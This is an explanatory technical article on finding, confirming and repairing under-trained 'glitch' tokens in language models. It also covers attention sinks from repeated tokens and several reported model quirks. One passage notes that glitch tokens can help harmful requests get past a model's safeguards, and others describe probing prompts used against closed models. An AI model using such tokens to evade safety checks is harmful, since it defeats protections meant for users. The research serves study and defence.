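The embedding (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and the embedding (0.003, 0.004) has length 0.005, so the second token is more likely to be under-trained. Ranking tokens by embedding length works because the embedding of a token that doesn't appear in training either shrinks towards zero or keeps its starting value, which is usually small.

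In a tied model the output gradients also change the row, so its length says little about how often the token occurred. Land and Bartolo use direction instead. They start with a set R of tokens that the model almost certainly never saw, and average their output embeddings:

u_ref = (1/|R|) Σ u_i, over every token i in R

Then they calculate the cosine distance between this average and each token's output embedding:

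C_i = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors of unused tokens become more similar during training, so a small distance suggests that a token is under-trained.

For example, suppose the two reference tokens have output embeddings (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1). Their average is (0.4, 0). Three other tokens then rank as follows:

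| Output embedding | Length | Cosine distance from (0.4, 0) | Rank as a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.24, 0.07) | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.8 | 3 |

Doubling the length of any of these embeddings would leave its distance unchanged.

For tied models, the method isn't fully automatic because someone has to choose the reference tokens. These can be reserved placeholders, spare rows at the end of an embedding table that is larger than the vocabulary, or tokens for the bytes 0xF5 to 0xFF, which never appear in valid UTF-8.

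All the embeddings in a model may share a common component, which could hide the differences that identify under-trained tokens. Google's Gemma models have this problem to an unusual degree. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average embedding, and separately tried removing the direction in which the embeddings vary most, but neither was consistently better. Every version led to the same 49 confirmed tokens in GPT-2 Medium, while the count ranged from 2,889 to 3,310 in Gemma 2B.

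The standard indicator for untied models, the length of a token's input embedding, isn't always the best one. In Mistral 7B v0.3, ranking by this length led to 53 confirmed under-trained tokens, while ranking by cosine distance led to 63. The standard ranking must therefore have left at least ten of those 63 outside its top 2%.

### Confirming the candidates with prompts

Land and Bartolo test each candidate with three prompts that make repetition as easy as possible:

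| Prompt | What the model reads | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| A copying device | 19 completed trials in which the device outputs the candidate exactly as it was input, then the start of another trial | The candidate, in the same angled quotation marks |
| A question about meaning | An answer explaining that 'edslfkj' has no known meaning, then the same question about the candidate | An answer that begins with the candidate in quotation marks |
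| Endless repetition | Nine copies of the candidate in a row | Another copy |

None of the prompts requires a model trained to follow instructions, so they also work with base models. For each prompt, the model generates three tokens at temperature zero. The researchers find the candidate token's highest probability across all three positions and all three prompts, and confirm the token as under-trained if that probability is below 1%.

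Suppose a candidate's highest probabilities in the three prompts are 0.2%, 0.04% and 3%. The third result prevents it from being confirmed as under-trained, even if another token has a probability of 90% at that position and would be the model's actual answer. This makes the test strict about which tokens it confirms. The 19 completed trials also make it less likely to confirm strings that are merely unusual, since the model only has to continue a pattern.

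### The check against OLMo's training text

Developers rarely publish how often each token occurred in training, but the Allen Institute for AI supplied those counts for OLMo v1.7. Land and Bartolo compared them with the indicators and found strong correlations over ten orders of magnitude in frequency, not just among the rarest tokens.

They then ran the three prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens. The model failed on 191 of them. When the researchers tested only the top 2%, or 993 tokens, they confirmed 175. The shortlist therefore contained about 92% of the tokens that a full test would have confirmed, for a fiftieth of the work. Among the 48,582 tokens outside it, only 16 failed, or about one in 3,000. (The paper's summary table gives 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo instead of 175. Different indicators produced counts from 175 to 179, which probably explains the difference.)

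The prompts are necessary because a place in the top 2% doesn't confirm that a token is under-trained. Of the 993 candidates, 818 passed the prompt test.

The 2% cutoff suits OLMo, but it must have been too low for some other models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the candidates failed, and in Gemma 2B, 62% did. With failure rates that high, many more under-trained tokens probably rank just below the cutoff, so the confirmed counts for these two models are better read as minimums. A more careful search would continue down the ranking until failures became rare. Plotting the indicator can also help, because in most models the under-trained tokens form a separate peak near zero.

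The rankings and the prompts can also give conflicting results, as they do for Jamba's start-of-text marker and for foreign words that a model keeps translating into English. Land and Bartolo consider the embeddings more reliable than the prompts in both cases.

### Models with private weights

Outsiders can't rank a closed model's tokens this way, but its tokenizer is often public. The candidates can then come from an open-weight model that uses the same tokenizer, as they did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

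For Anthropic's Claude 2, Land and Bartolo had a tokenizer but no open model that shared it. They looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, because such tokens are likely to be left over from intermediate merges. One was "TrileptonPatTuple", which is part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Claude 2.1 failed on some of these strings, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

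The researchers asked closed models to reformat Python code containing a list called "passwords", and warned that changing any value would break the application. This gives the model a plausible reason to copy strange strings without correcting them. The researchers sometimes put a label such as "Mistral:" in front of the string, partly to avoid starting it with a space, because models often drop a space after a quotation mark even when the token is normal. Other prompts also worked, but this one produced fewer false alarms.

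Failures to repeat tokens can also reveal how models are related. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This fits evidence from a leaked early version that the model may derive from Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model instead failed on tokens that are typically under-trained in the company's smaller models.

### What gpt-oss shows about GPT-5

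OpenAI gave gpt-oss and GPT-5 essentially the same vocabulary, so outsiders can use the open weights of gpt-oss to choose tokens for testing GPT-5. The weights also show that ranking by length can miss important tokens.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* plots the length of every row in the embedding table. Roughly 936 tokens, most of them reserved markers, probably never occurred in training, and their rows have lengths around 2. Common English tokens have some of the longest rows, such as " accordingly" at 246.7 and " code" at 243.7. Several Chinese gambling and pornography phrases also have rows with lengths above 200. If these phrases had never occurred in training, weight decay should have made their rows as short as those of the reserved markers.

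The post doesn't explain why the rows are so long. The phrases may have occurred a few times, and the Adam optimizer, which gives rare tokens relatively large updates, may have moved their rows far. A commenter pointed out that the post's interpretation of the short rows also depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay and whether the embeddings are tied. In any case, a search limited to the shortest rows would find the reserved markers but miss the spam.

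To see what the models had learned, the author asked GPT-5, its two smaller versions and both gpt-oss models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name the language of each. Each model had four attempts per token. Claude 4 served as a control and always answered correctly, so the phrases weren't too obscure to translate.

Of the 49 phrases in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right in all four attempts, 12 in some, and 19 in none. One phrase, a gambling site's "invitation code", appears twice, presumably because the vocabulary has one token for it with a leading space and one without. GPT-5 translated one version correctly two or three times out of four but never translated the other. If these are two separate tokens, the difference is further evidence that the failure depends on the token, not the phrase.

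The post concludes that OpenAI trained the models on the phrases they recognize. This inference is sound because the model receives only an ID and could not work out the meaning of a token it had never encountered. The post also concludes that the unrecognized phrases were unlikely to have been in the training data, which is less certain. A phrase could have occurred too rarely, or in too uninformative a context, for the model to learn a translation. The long rows make it even less likely that the phrases were completely absent.

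The author also counted the GitHub search results for each phrase, as some repositories there contain spam and others contain lists of phrases to block. Phrases with more results tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.448. The author considers this only weak evidence that GitHub was the source, since the same phrases may be more common across the web.

### Searching by behaviour

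Other researchers begin with the model's answers and use the embeddings only to decide which tokens to try next. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to repeat tokens, spell them with hyphens between the letters and give their length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies.

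They noticed that glitch tokens tend to lie close together among the embeddings, and built a search program called GlitchHunter to exploit this. It works in four steps:

1. Link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours.
2. Divide the resulting network into clusters.
3. Test a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster, and keep the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens.
4. Repeat the process with the tokens that remain, until no more drop out.

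On eight open-weight models, GlitchHunter found an average of 63% of the glitch tokens, and 99% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens. Its eight reported running times average 83 minutes, compared with 365 minutes for testing every token.

GlitchHunter did much worse in a later comparison. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave each search method 2,000 tries on Llama-2-7b-chat, and GlitchHunter found only 126 glitch tokens. Li and colleagues had reported 1,494 for the same model, with no false positives. The later study counted only tokens that failed several repetition prompts, so the totals should differ, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on GlitchHunter's reported precision.

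GlitchMiner, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, looks for tokens that make the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token and calculates the entropy of the probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

If the right token has a probability of 0.98 and two others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.11. If each of the three has a probability of one third, the entropy is about 1.10. In all ten models the researchers tested, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones.

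Calculating the entropy for every token would take as many prompts as testing them all, so GlitchMiner estimates it. The search starts from the token with the shortest embedding, e_0, and calculates both its entropy and the gradient g, which shows how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly. It then estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens that it hasn't yet tested:

H(t) ≈ H(t_0) + g · (e_t − e_0)

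For instance, if the starting entropy is 1.5, the gradient is (2, −1) and a neighbour's embedding differs by (0.1, −0.1), its estimated entropy is 1.8. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy and repeats the process. The estimate is reliable only over short distances, and the search found far fewer glitch tokens when it wasn't restricted to near neighbours.

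A suspected token counts only if the model also fails to repeat it with two further prompts, one based on GlitchHunter's and one on Land and Bartolo's. The model fails if its prediction doesn't match the token; there is no 1% threshold as in Land and Bartolo's own test.

The table shows how many glitch tokens each method found in its first 1,000 and 2,000 tries:

| Model | Tries | Ranking by embeddings | GlitchMiner |
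|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 664 | 568 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2,000 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 1,000 | 553.9 | 612.0 |
| Average of ten models | 2,000 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) claims in its conference version that its method consistently outperforms existing approaches. In the preprint's results, however, simply ranking tokens by their embeddings did better in some cases and was only about 10% behind on average. In Llama 3.1, the ranking was better at finding the first few hundred tokens, while GlitchMiner kept finding new ones for longer. A developer could reasonably start with the ranking and switch to GlitchMiner's entropy search when the ranking stops finding new tokens.

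Searching for uncertainty also probably misses some under-trained tokens. Some wrong answers are very stable, such as "Deity" for " Dragonbound". When a model is confidently wrong about a token, the entropy is low, so the search is unlikely to move towards that token.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) present the broadest of these tests, GlitchQuiz, in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. They modelled it on how people learn a language. It uses the same three tasks as GlitchHunter with more varied prompts, and they say it surpasses earlier detection methods. Their main concern was safety, because glitch tokens can help a harmful request get past a model's safeguards. A broad definition of glitch tokens suits that purpose, since a token that defeats a safeguard is a problem whether or not it is under-trained.

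### Why the counts disagree

The results for Meta's Llama 3 models, which share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, differ by a factor of 40:

| Source | Model | Tokens tested | What counts as a failure | Failures | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | Best probability below 1% | 556 | 0.43% |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2,000 | Wrong prediction with all repetition prompts | 1,164 | 0.91% |
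| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All | Not an exact copy | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All | Copying or spelling error | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All | Copying, spelling or counting error | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The smaller studies tested only about 2% of the vocabulary, but this probably explains little of the gap between their counts and 11,733. In OLMo, testing the whole vocabulary raised the count only from 175 to 191. If Llama 3 is similar, a complete test would have raised Land and Bartolo's count from 556 to about 607.

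The threshold for passing matters much more. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 3% passes Land and Bartolo's test, but it fails an exact copying test if any other token ranks first. One of Land and Bartolo's prompts also gives the model more help because it includes 19 correct copies, while the test in the GlitchPatch study only instructs the model to repeat the string. The GlitchPatch study also includes the partial UTF-8 tokens that Land and Bartolo set aside. Part of the gap may come from the models, since one is a base model and the other is a later model trained to follow instructions.

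The number of tokens identified in Llama 2 7B depends heavily on the prompt, even when the tasks are similar. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in the base model. In the chat version, Wu and colleagues found 532 in 2,000 tries, and Li and colleagues' results imply a total of about 2,300. The GlitchProber study, which asked the model only to repeat tokens, counted 6,425. Li and colleagues also counted spelling and length errors but found fewer failures, perhaps partly because they started the model's answer with phrases such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string".

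These totals differ because they measure different things. Land and Bartolo's count comes closest to counting under-trained tokens, though it misses milder cases. The larger totals show how often a user might get a wrong answer to a particular kind of request.

### Poor spelling, poor counting and word fragments

Spelling and counting errors are weak evidence of under-training because a model can make them with very common tokens. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y" in Li and colleagues' tests, apparently mixing it with "hyphen", which was in the prompt. Llama-2-7b-chat gave the length of "Bitmap" as 7.

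Li and colleagues also counted how often their glitch tokens occur in ordinary data. In one collection of ChatGPT conversations, the tokens that GPT-4 had failed on made up 2.4% of the text, or about 5.5 million occurrences. Even if GPT-4 had failed on all 7,895 tokens in the study, they would average about 700 occurrences each in a collection of only 231 million tokens. The researchers cite this as evidence that glitch tokens are a practical problem. It also suggests that many of these tokens aren't rare, so under-training probably isn't why the model fails on them.

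Larger models make fewer of these counting errors with the same vocabulary. In the GlitchPatch tests by Tang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B failed only the counting task on 5,447 tokens, and the 70B version did so on 2,390. The count fell similarly from the smaller to the larger Gemma 4 model, from 13,135 to 6,485. Repetition failures fell much less in Llama, from 11,733 to 10,049. Because the larger models avoid more than half of the counting errors with the same vocabulary, the results suggest that rare training examples are not the main cause of those errors.

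The answer limit may also have increased the number of spelling failures. The GlitchPatch tests allow the model 64 tokens per answer, but spelling a 40-character string with a separator after each letter could take about 80. The model might therefore fail on a long token that it could spell correctly under a higher limit.

Word fragments are harder to classify. If a model fails to repeat "ertain", the token may be under-trained, or the model may have changed it because it resembles a typo. GPT-3.5 returned "romantic" when asked to repeat "romatic", and GPT-4 spelled "ngthen", the end of "strengthen", as "t-h-e-n-t-h-e-n". GPT-4o turned "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", into "Chanceability". These answers keep part of the original spelling, unlike the answer "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

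Repetitive prompts help distinguish a poorly trained token from a word fragment that the model learned but corrects. After 19 exact copies of "ertain", a model that learned the token is unlikely to change it to "certain", so continued failure to repeat it would suggest that the token is poorly trained. The token's embedding provides a second check. If it resembles the embeddings of common tokens, the model probably learned the fragment and is correcting it.

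### False alarms from quotation marks, spaces and translation

Some failures come from the test and have nothing to do with the token:

| Cause | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | A token that starts with punctuation merges with the quotation mark before it, so the model receives different tokens | Tokenize the whole prompt and look for the intended ID |
| Leading spaces | The model returns the right word without its space, which is a different token | Put a label before the token, or compare the text without the space |
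| Translation | The model gives the token's meaning in English | Compare the answer with the meaning, and look at the embedding |
| Refusal | The model declines to repeat an offensive word | Read the answer before counting it as a failure |

Land and Bartolo vary the quotation marks and spacing across their three prompts to avoid the first two problems, which works because a token needs to pass only one prompt. A test with a single prompt and exact scoring lacks this protection. Counts of glitch tokens can also include refusals. When GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word for disabled people, Li and colleagues recorded the refusal as "incapability", one of their symptoms of glitch tokens, although a refusal suggests that the model understood the word.

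Quotation marks and spaces in the prompt can also hide an under-trained token. The GPT-4 vocabulary has many tokens that begin with a punctuation mark or a tab, such as "$PostalCodesNL". If the prompt has a space in front of one of these, the tokenizer may split the string differently. The model then copies a few ordinary sub-tokens without difficulty, and the token appears fine even though the model never received it. Checking that the token's ID appears in the finished prompt prevents this mistake.

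## Ruling out other causes of derailed output

A loop or a nonsensical reply doesn't always come from an under-trained token, and some well-known recent cases probably have other causes. The phrase "repeating a token" can refer to two different failures. In one, a user asks the model to reproduce an under-trained token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" once, and the model gets it wrong on the first attempt. In the other, the model's text derails after a token has recurred hundreds or thousands of times in the prompt or in its own output, which can happen even with a common token such as "the".

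### Long runs of one token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the second failure to attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one at every position, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is useful to that head. Transformers tend to put this spare weight on the first token, which becomes an attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants. The sink contributes little to the result, but earlier research found that models need it to write fluently.

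The sink arises in two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token. One or two neurons in an early layer then respond to the mark and add very large values to the token's hidden state. These values cause later layers to attend heavily to that token.

In Llama 2, the first layer identifies the first token without using a position number. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the relevant attention heads give more weight to any token other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so these heads produce a different result for it than for later tokens in ordinary text.

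A long run of one word defeats this method. The output of a head is a weighted average of vectors v_j, which it computes from the tokens it attends to:

output = Σ a_j v_j, where Σ a_j = 1

If every token is "the", every v_j in the first layer is the same vector v, and the average is v however the head distributes its attention. A "the" at the start of a text also gets v, because it can attend only to itself. Suppose ten other words come before the run and the head gives every position equal weight. After 10 copies of "the", the other words supply half of the average. After 1,000 copies, they supply about 1%, so later layers receive almost the same signal as they would at the start of a text.

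Yona and colleagues prove that the two cases become indistinguishable as the run grows, if the model uses position only to calculate attention weights. Llama and Mistral models do this. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so its v_j differ even within a run, and the proof doesn't cover it.

The researchers needed about 450 copies of a token to create a false sink in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Land and Bartolo's test for under-trained tokens includes a prompt with nine copies in a row, far too few to create a false sink in those models.

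To test their explanation, the researchers set the output of the suspected neurons to zero while Llama 2 read 1,200 copies of a word. The very large hidden states shrank for both the repeated words and the actual first token, so the same neurons produce both. The researchers then wrote a patch that leaves the first token alone and holds a neuron at its normal value everywhere else. Without the patch, when given repeated copies of "poem", Llama 1 produced "poetry" and "rhyming" in one example and a passage about the Industrial Revolution in another. With the patch, the model kept repeating "company" as instructed. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points in each of three models.

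The neuron experiment is good evidence for what causes the false sinks. The evidence that these sinks cause the strange text is weaker, because the paper gives examples of the patch working but no success rate. Some words, including "dust" and "Another", never produced a sink in Llama 2. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that long runs can also lead a model to output text from its training data, and Yona and colleagues could not explain how the sinks would cause that.

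The position of the first error usually distinguishes the two failures. A model tends to get an under-trained token wrong on the first copy, but it gets a common word wrong only after a long run of correct copies.

### Unfamiliar pairs of incomplete tokens

A failure can also depend on a combination of two tokens, even if the model learned each one well. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes. They hypothesized that a model relies heavily on neighbouring tokens to interpret such a fragment, so an unfamiliar neighbour could cause an error.

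Suppose a tokenizer has one token for the bytes E2 82 and another for the byte A0. In UTF-8, E2 82 begins both the rupee sign ₹ and the won sign ₩, and A0 ends many characters, including à. Both tokens could occur millions of times in training. Together they encode ₠, a currency sign that hardly anyone uses, so the pair may almost never occur in the training data.

The researchers combined well-trained incomplete tokens into improbable pairs and found that models often hallucinated when processing the resulting phrases. Tokenizing the same phrases differently reduced hallucinations by 90% in Llama 3.1, so the characters themselves were not the main problem.

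Given this result, a successful sub-token replacement doesn't show whether an under-trained token or an improbable pair caused the derailed output, because a different split can fix either problem. A better check is to test each incomplete token within a character that it commonly helps encode. If the model handles both characters, the pair is the likely cause.

Testing tokens one at a time won't find these failures either. In a vocabulary with 1,000 incomplete tokens, those tokens can form a million ordered pairs, although many of the pairs aren't valid text.

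### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, had no seahorse emoji. Users discovered that year that ChatGPT and several other chatbots, when asked for one, often wrote that it existed, printed a horse, a fish or a dragon, called this a mistake and tried again, sometimes for many lines.

The prompt contains only ordinary words, and the problem arises when the model turns its hidden state into output. The programmer Theia Vogel scored the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B's intermediate layers against the output embeddings. In some of the later layers, the top candidates included "sea", "horse" and the opening bytes of an emoji. This suggests that the model was preparing to output a seahorse emoji just as it would an emoji that exists. Since no sequence of tokens produces a seahorse emoji, the model outputs something similar.

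The available substitutes have similar byte encodings as well as similar meanings. In UTF-8, the horse face, tropical fish and dragon emojis all begin with the bytes F0 9F 90 and differ only in the fourth. All 64 possible fourth bytes are already assigned to other animals or parts of animals. Once the model has printed one of these emojis, the wrong emoji becomes part of the text it reads, which can lead it to correct itself and then fail again.

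Asking the model to repeat the word "seahorse" and to produce an emoji that exists, such as an octopus, distinguishes a failure caused by the missing seahorse emoji from one caused by a glitch token. If the model does both correctly, it can process the word and produce emojis, so the missing emoji is the more likely cause.

### Claude Opus 5 and "see the below —"

In late July 2026, users of Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 began sharing its replies to the message "see the below —", which had nothing after the dash. The model sometimes wrote a story or a conversation between a user and an assistant instead of asking what was missing. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) suggested that the model was completing what looked like an unfinished user message. A request to "see the math proof below" produced a proof. When Hruss asked the model why it had written such text, its answers consistently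 attributed the text to the user.

The blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) measured a related effect. The blogger used Opus 5 itself to run 649 tests through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's own interface. Replies averaged 1,849 tokens for two number signs, which start a heading in the Markdown text format, and 1,326 for three hyphens, which make a dividing line. They averaged 96 tokens for two hyphens and 34 for "hi".

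Two of the blog's experiments support the idea of an unfinished message. In the first, the message was the start of a document header and ended with the line "layout: post". Some replies began with "_id", "_title" or "_categories", which turn "post" into longer names such as "post_id". This is hard to explain except as a continuation of the user's exact characters. The second experiment changed the system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before a conversation. With no system prompt, a message of three hyphens produced documents in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts, depending on the settings. With one that described a user chatting through a messaging interface, it produced none in 24. The message was the same each time, so the change in context caused the difference.

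The exact characters mattered, which may be why the behaviour reminded people of glitch tokens. The HTML code for a dividing line had no effect, and one reader of Hruss's post could reproduce the behaviour only after replacing one kind of dash with another. But hyphens and number signs are extremely common in web pages and computer code, so a model would have had plenty of opportunity to learn them.

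The behaviour also varied between users. One reader saw it in about 70% of attempts, while another failed to trigger it more than 30 times in Anthropic's app before succeeding through the developer interface. It seemed to occur on Opus 4.8 too.

Some users feared that the replies contained other people's private prompts. Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, considered this very unlikely because the supposed user messages were full of Claude's favourite phrases, and many included details from Nicholls's saved memories. The original prompt stopped working reliably on Opus 5 after 2 August, possibly because of a patch, but Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote.

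### The GPT-6 loop

In their *GlitchPatch* preprint, Tang and colleagues cite two cases as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. The first is Hruss's post, and the second is a GPT-6 bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". The blog's measurements make the first case doubtful. The preprint doesn't identify a faulty token in the second case, and it tests only ten models with public weights, not GPT-6. An under-trained token could cause such a loop, but there seems to be no published evidence that one did.

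Loops also occur with words that every large model has learned well. In *Repeated Word Filling Context Window During Translation*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that GPT-4.1 nano had started to repeat "systemic" after weeks without a noticeable problem. Another output in the thread listed ever higher paragraph numbers, so the model was repeating a pattern rather than a token. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported seeing about 1,000 copies of "are" in Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning. Someone replied that this was a known problem that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex models.

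Once a loop begins, it can probably sustain itself, because each new copy of a word gives the attention heads that copy earlier text another example to follow. The repeated word may therefore be unrelated to what started the loop. To show that a particular token caused the loop, someone would need the full prompt and the model version, and would have to show that replacing only that token stops the loop.

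### Checking a suspect token

The following procedure uses one prompt and changes as little as possible at each step. It works best at temperature zero, with several runs of each version in case the answers vary.

1. **Inspect the token IDs.** Tokenize the finished prompt, including the system prompt and any chat formatting. Check whether the suspect string is a single token, whether it contains incomplete characters, and how often it recurs.
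2. **Change the leading space.** This normally gives the string a different ID or splits it into several tokens. Inspect the new IDs as well, because removing the space from " SolidGoldMagikarp" leaves "GoldMagikarp", which is another glitch token.
3. **Replace the token with sub-tokens of the same string.** The program has to send their IDs directly to the model. If it sends text, the tokenizer will merge the pieces back into the original token.
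4. **Compare it with a well-trained token.** Put a common single token of similar length and type into the same prompt.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The string consists of several common tokens | The cause is probably elsewhere in the prompt or the task |
| Only the single-token version fails, and the well-trained token passes | The suspect is a glitch token and may be under-trained |
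| Two incomplete tokens fail together but work in common characters | The pair is unfamiliar |
| Hundreds of copies are correct before the first error | The long run has created a false attention sink |
| The well-trained token fails too | The prompt, the task or the scoring is at fault |
| The sub-tokens also fail | The test is inconclusive, so try another split |

Splitting a glitch token into smaller tokens often fails to fix the output. For three models, Tang and colleagues split each glitch token into the two parts that its final merge had joined, which fixed only 38% to 44% of the tokens. Splitting them into characters or bytes fixed at most 54%, while choosing a split for each token separately fixed 85% to 89%. One failed replacement is therefore weak evidence that the token is sound.

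An unusual split can also cause errors by itself. Qwen3.8-27B handled "Infrastructure" correctly as one token but failed at least one of the tests when it received the word as three tokens, so it's worth splitting the comparison token too.

The same steps can be applied to the "fortawesome" error from the same preprint, in which a model described a game about building forts instead of the icon library. The string has eleven ordinary letters and appears once, so neither incomplete characters nor a long run of repeats can explain the error. The preprint doesn't report the effect of a leading space, but it does report that the model described the icon library when the name was written as "fort awesome". This suggests that the token caused the error, although the extra space might have made the name easier to recognize.

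When the developer replaced the token with sub-tokens that spell the same text, the model again described the library, so the extra space wasn't necessary. A comparison with a well-trained token would add little here because the prompt already works with the sub-tokens. It would have been more useful if the replacement had failed, since the developer would then have needed to know whether the model could answer that kind of question at all.

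These results are enough to call "fortawesome" a glitch token in that model. To show that it is under-trained, a developer would also need to check its embedding and run Land and Bartolo's stricter repetition prompts.

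## Repairing the tokens or keeping them out of the vocabulary

Before training a model, developers can keep most under-trained tokens out of the vocabulary, mainly by building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training text. After training, when an under-trained token already has an ID and a poor embedding, they can change the model's weights, correct its activations while it runs, or give it different IDs for the same string.

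### Checks before the main training run

Land and Bartolo recommend preprocessing the tokenizer's corpus, the model's training text and users' prompts in the same way. They single out carriage returns and the names of special tokens, which can appear as ordinary text in both training data and prompts. The tokenizer's corpus should also be representative of the model's training text. A mismatch can matter a lot, as GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a vocabulary but differ widely in their number of under-trained tokens.

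After building the tokenizer, the developer can re-encode every vocabulary entry to find unreachable tokens. This check found that the Gemma and Yi tokenizers broke up HTML tags that had their own special tokens, and Google released a fix for Gemma. The check can miss errors. StableLM2 splits numbers into single digits, so the multi-digit tokens it inherited should have been unreachable. A configuration error hid this at first, and only the embeddings showed that the tokens were untrained.

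Before paying for the full run, a developer can train a small model on a sample of the real data and inspect its embeddings to catch under-trained tokens that the re-encoding check misses. Land and Bartolo also suggest testing on a different corpus. For example, if the tab character looks untrained after a run on the main corpus but not after a run on another one, preprocessing probably removed the tabs from the main corpus.

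Their last suggestion is to limit how much one document can add to a pair's count when BPE chooses its merges. With a limit of c, the count could be

count(a, b) = Σ min(n_d, c), over every document d

where n_d is the number of times the pair occurs in document d. If c is 10, a pair that occurs 1,000 times in one file counts as 10, while a pair that occurs once in each of 1,000 files still counts as 1,000. A limit like this would probably have kept the Java filler text out of StarCoder2's vocabulary. It might not have stopped the r/counting usernames, because those posts were spread over many pages, so a limit per website may be necessary as well. Land and Bartolo offer the idea for future research and did not test it.

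### Removing fragments from the vocabulary

Matching the two corpora doesn't prevent fragments such as "FFIRMED", because BPE keeps every intermediate unit in the vocabulary. *Scaffold-BPE* (Lian, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) changes BPE so that the algorithm can use fragments to build longer tokens without passing them to the model.

After each merge of a and b into a new token t, the program subtracts the count of t from the counts of a and b. If either remaining count is lower than that of the most frequent pair still waiting to be merged, the program marks that part as a scaffold token and removes it from the vocabulary. The token can return later if it reaches the front of the queue again.

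For example, when almost every " TheNitrome" merges into " TheNitromeFan", the few that remain are far less frequent than the next pair to be merged, so Scaffold-BPE marks " TheNitrome" as a scaffold token. The full username stays in the vocabulary because it was frequent in the tokenizer's corpus. Scaffold-BPE therefore removes fragments but not strings that are common in the tokenizer's training text and rare in the model's.

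The tokenizer still uses scaffold tokens as intermediate steps when it encodes text. For example, it forms "zona" on the way to "Arizona", which it outputs as a single token. If "zona" is left over at the end, the tokenizer splits it into "zon" and "a", both normal tokens. In a 32,000-token vocabulary built from the Pile, scaffold tokens amounted to about 6%, which is within the range that Sun and colleagues found for leftover fragments in other tokenizers.

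Lian and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, once with ordinary BPE and once with their version. Their version raised the smallest model's scores, at 468 million parameters, from 58.64% to 60.52% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 66.57% to 68.69% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. The largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, gained 2.08 points on BoolQ and 2.90 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

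These are useful gains for a change that adds nothing to the model. But the benchmarks measure general ability, so they don't show how many glitch tokens the method prevents. Some of the improvement may come from giving the freed vocabulary slots to more frequent strings.

BPE-dropout instead keeps the fragments in the vocabulary and varies how the tokenizer splits the training text. If the tokenizer sometimes splits "Arizona" into pieces, the model gets trained on "zona". Land and Bartolo point out that nobody has directly compared this technique with the alternatives on state-of-the-art models. Lian and colleagues found that combining BPE-dropout with Scaffold-BPE improved results further.

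### Changing a finished model

The obvious way to repair a finished model, fine-tuning it on examples of the glitch tokens with correct answers, can damage its other abilities. In the GlitchProber study, Zhang and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7b-chat with 3,000 repetition questions. The model's score on MMLU, a test with four options per question, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give. Its success rate on HumanEval's programming problems fell from 12.9% to 0.9%.

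Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, found much milder damage when they fine-tuned the same model on its glitch tokens, with MMLU dropping from 46.38% to 42.34%. The harm evidently depends on the training recipe, but in both cases the model lost some of its general ability.

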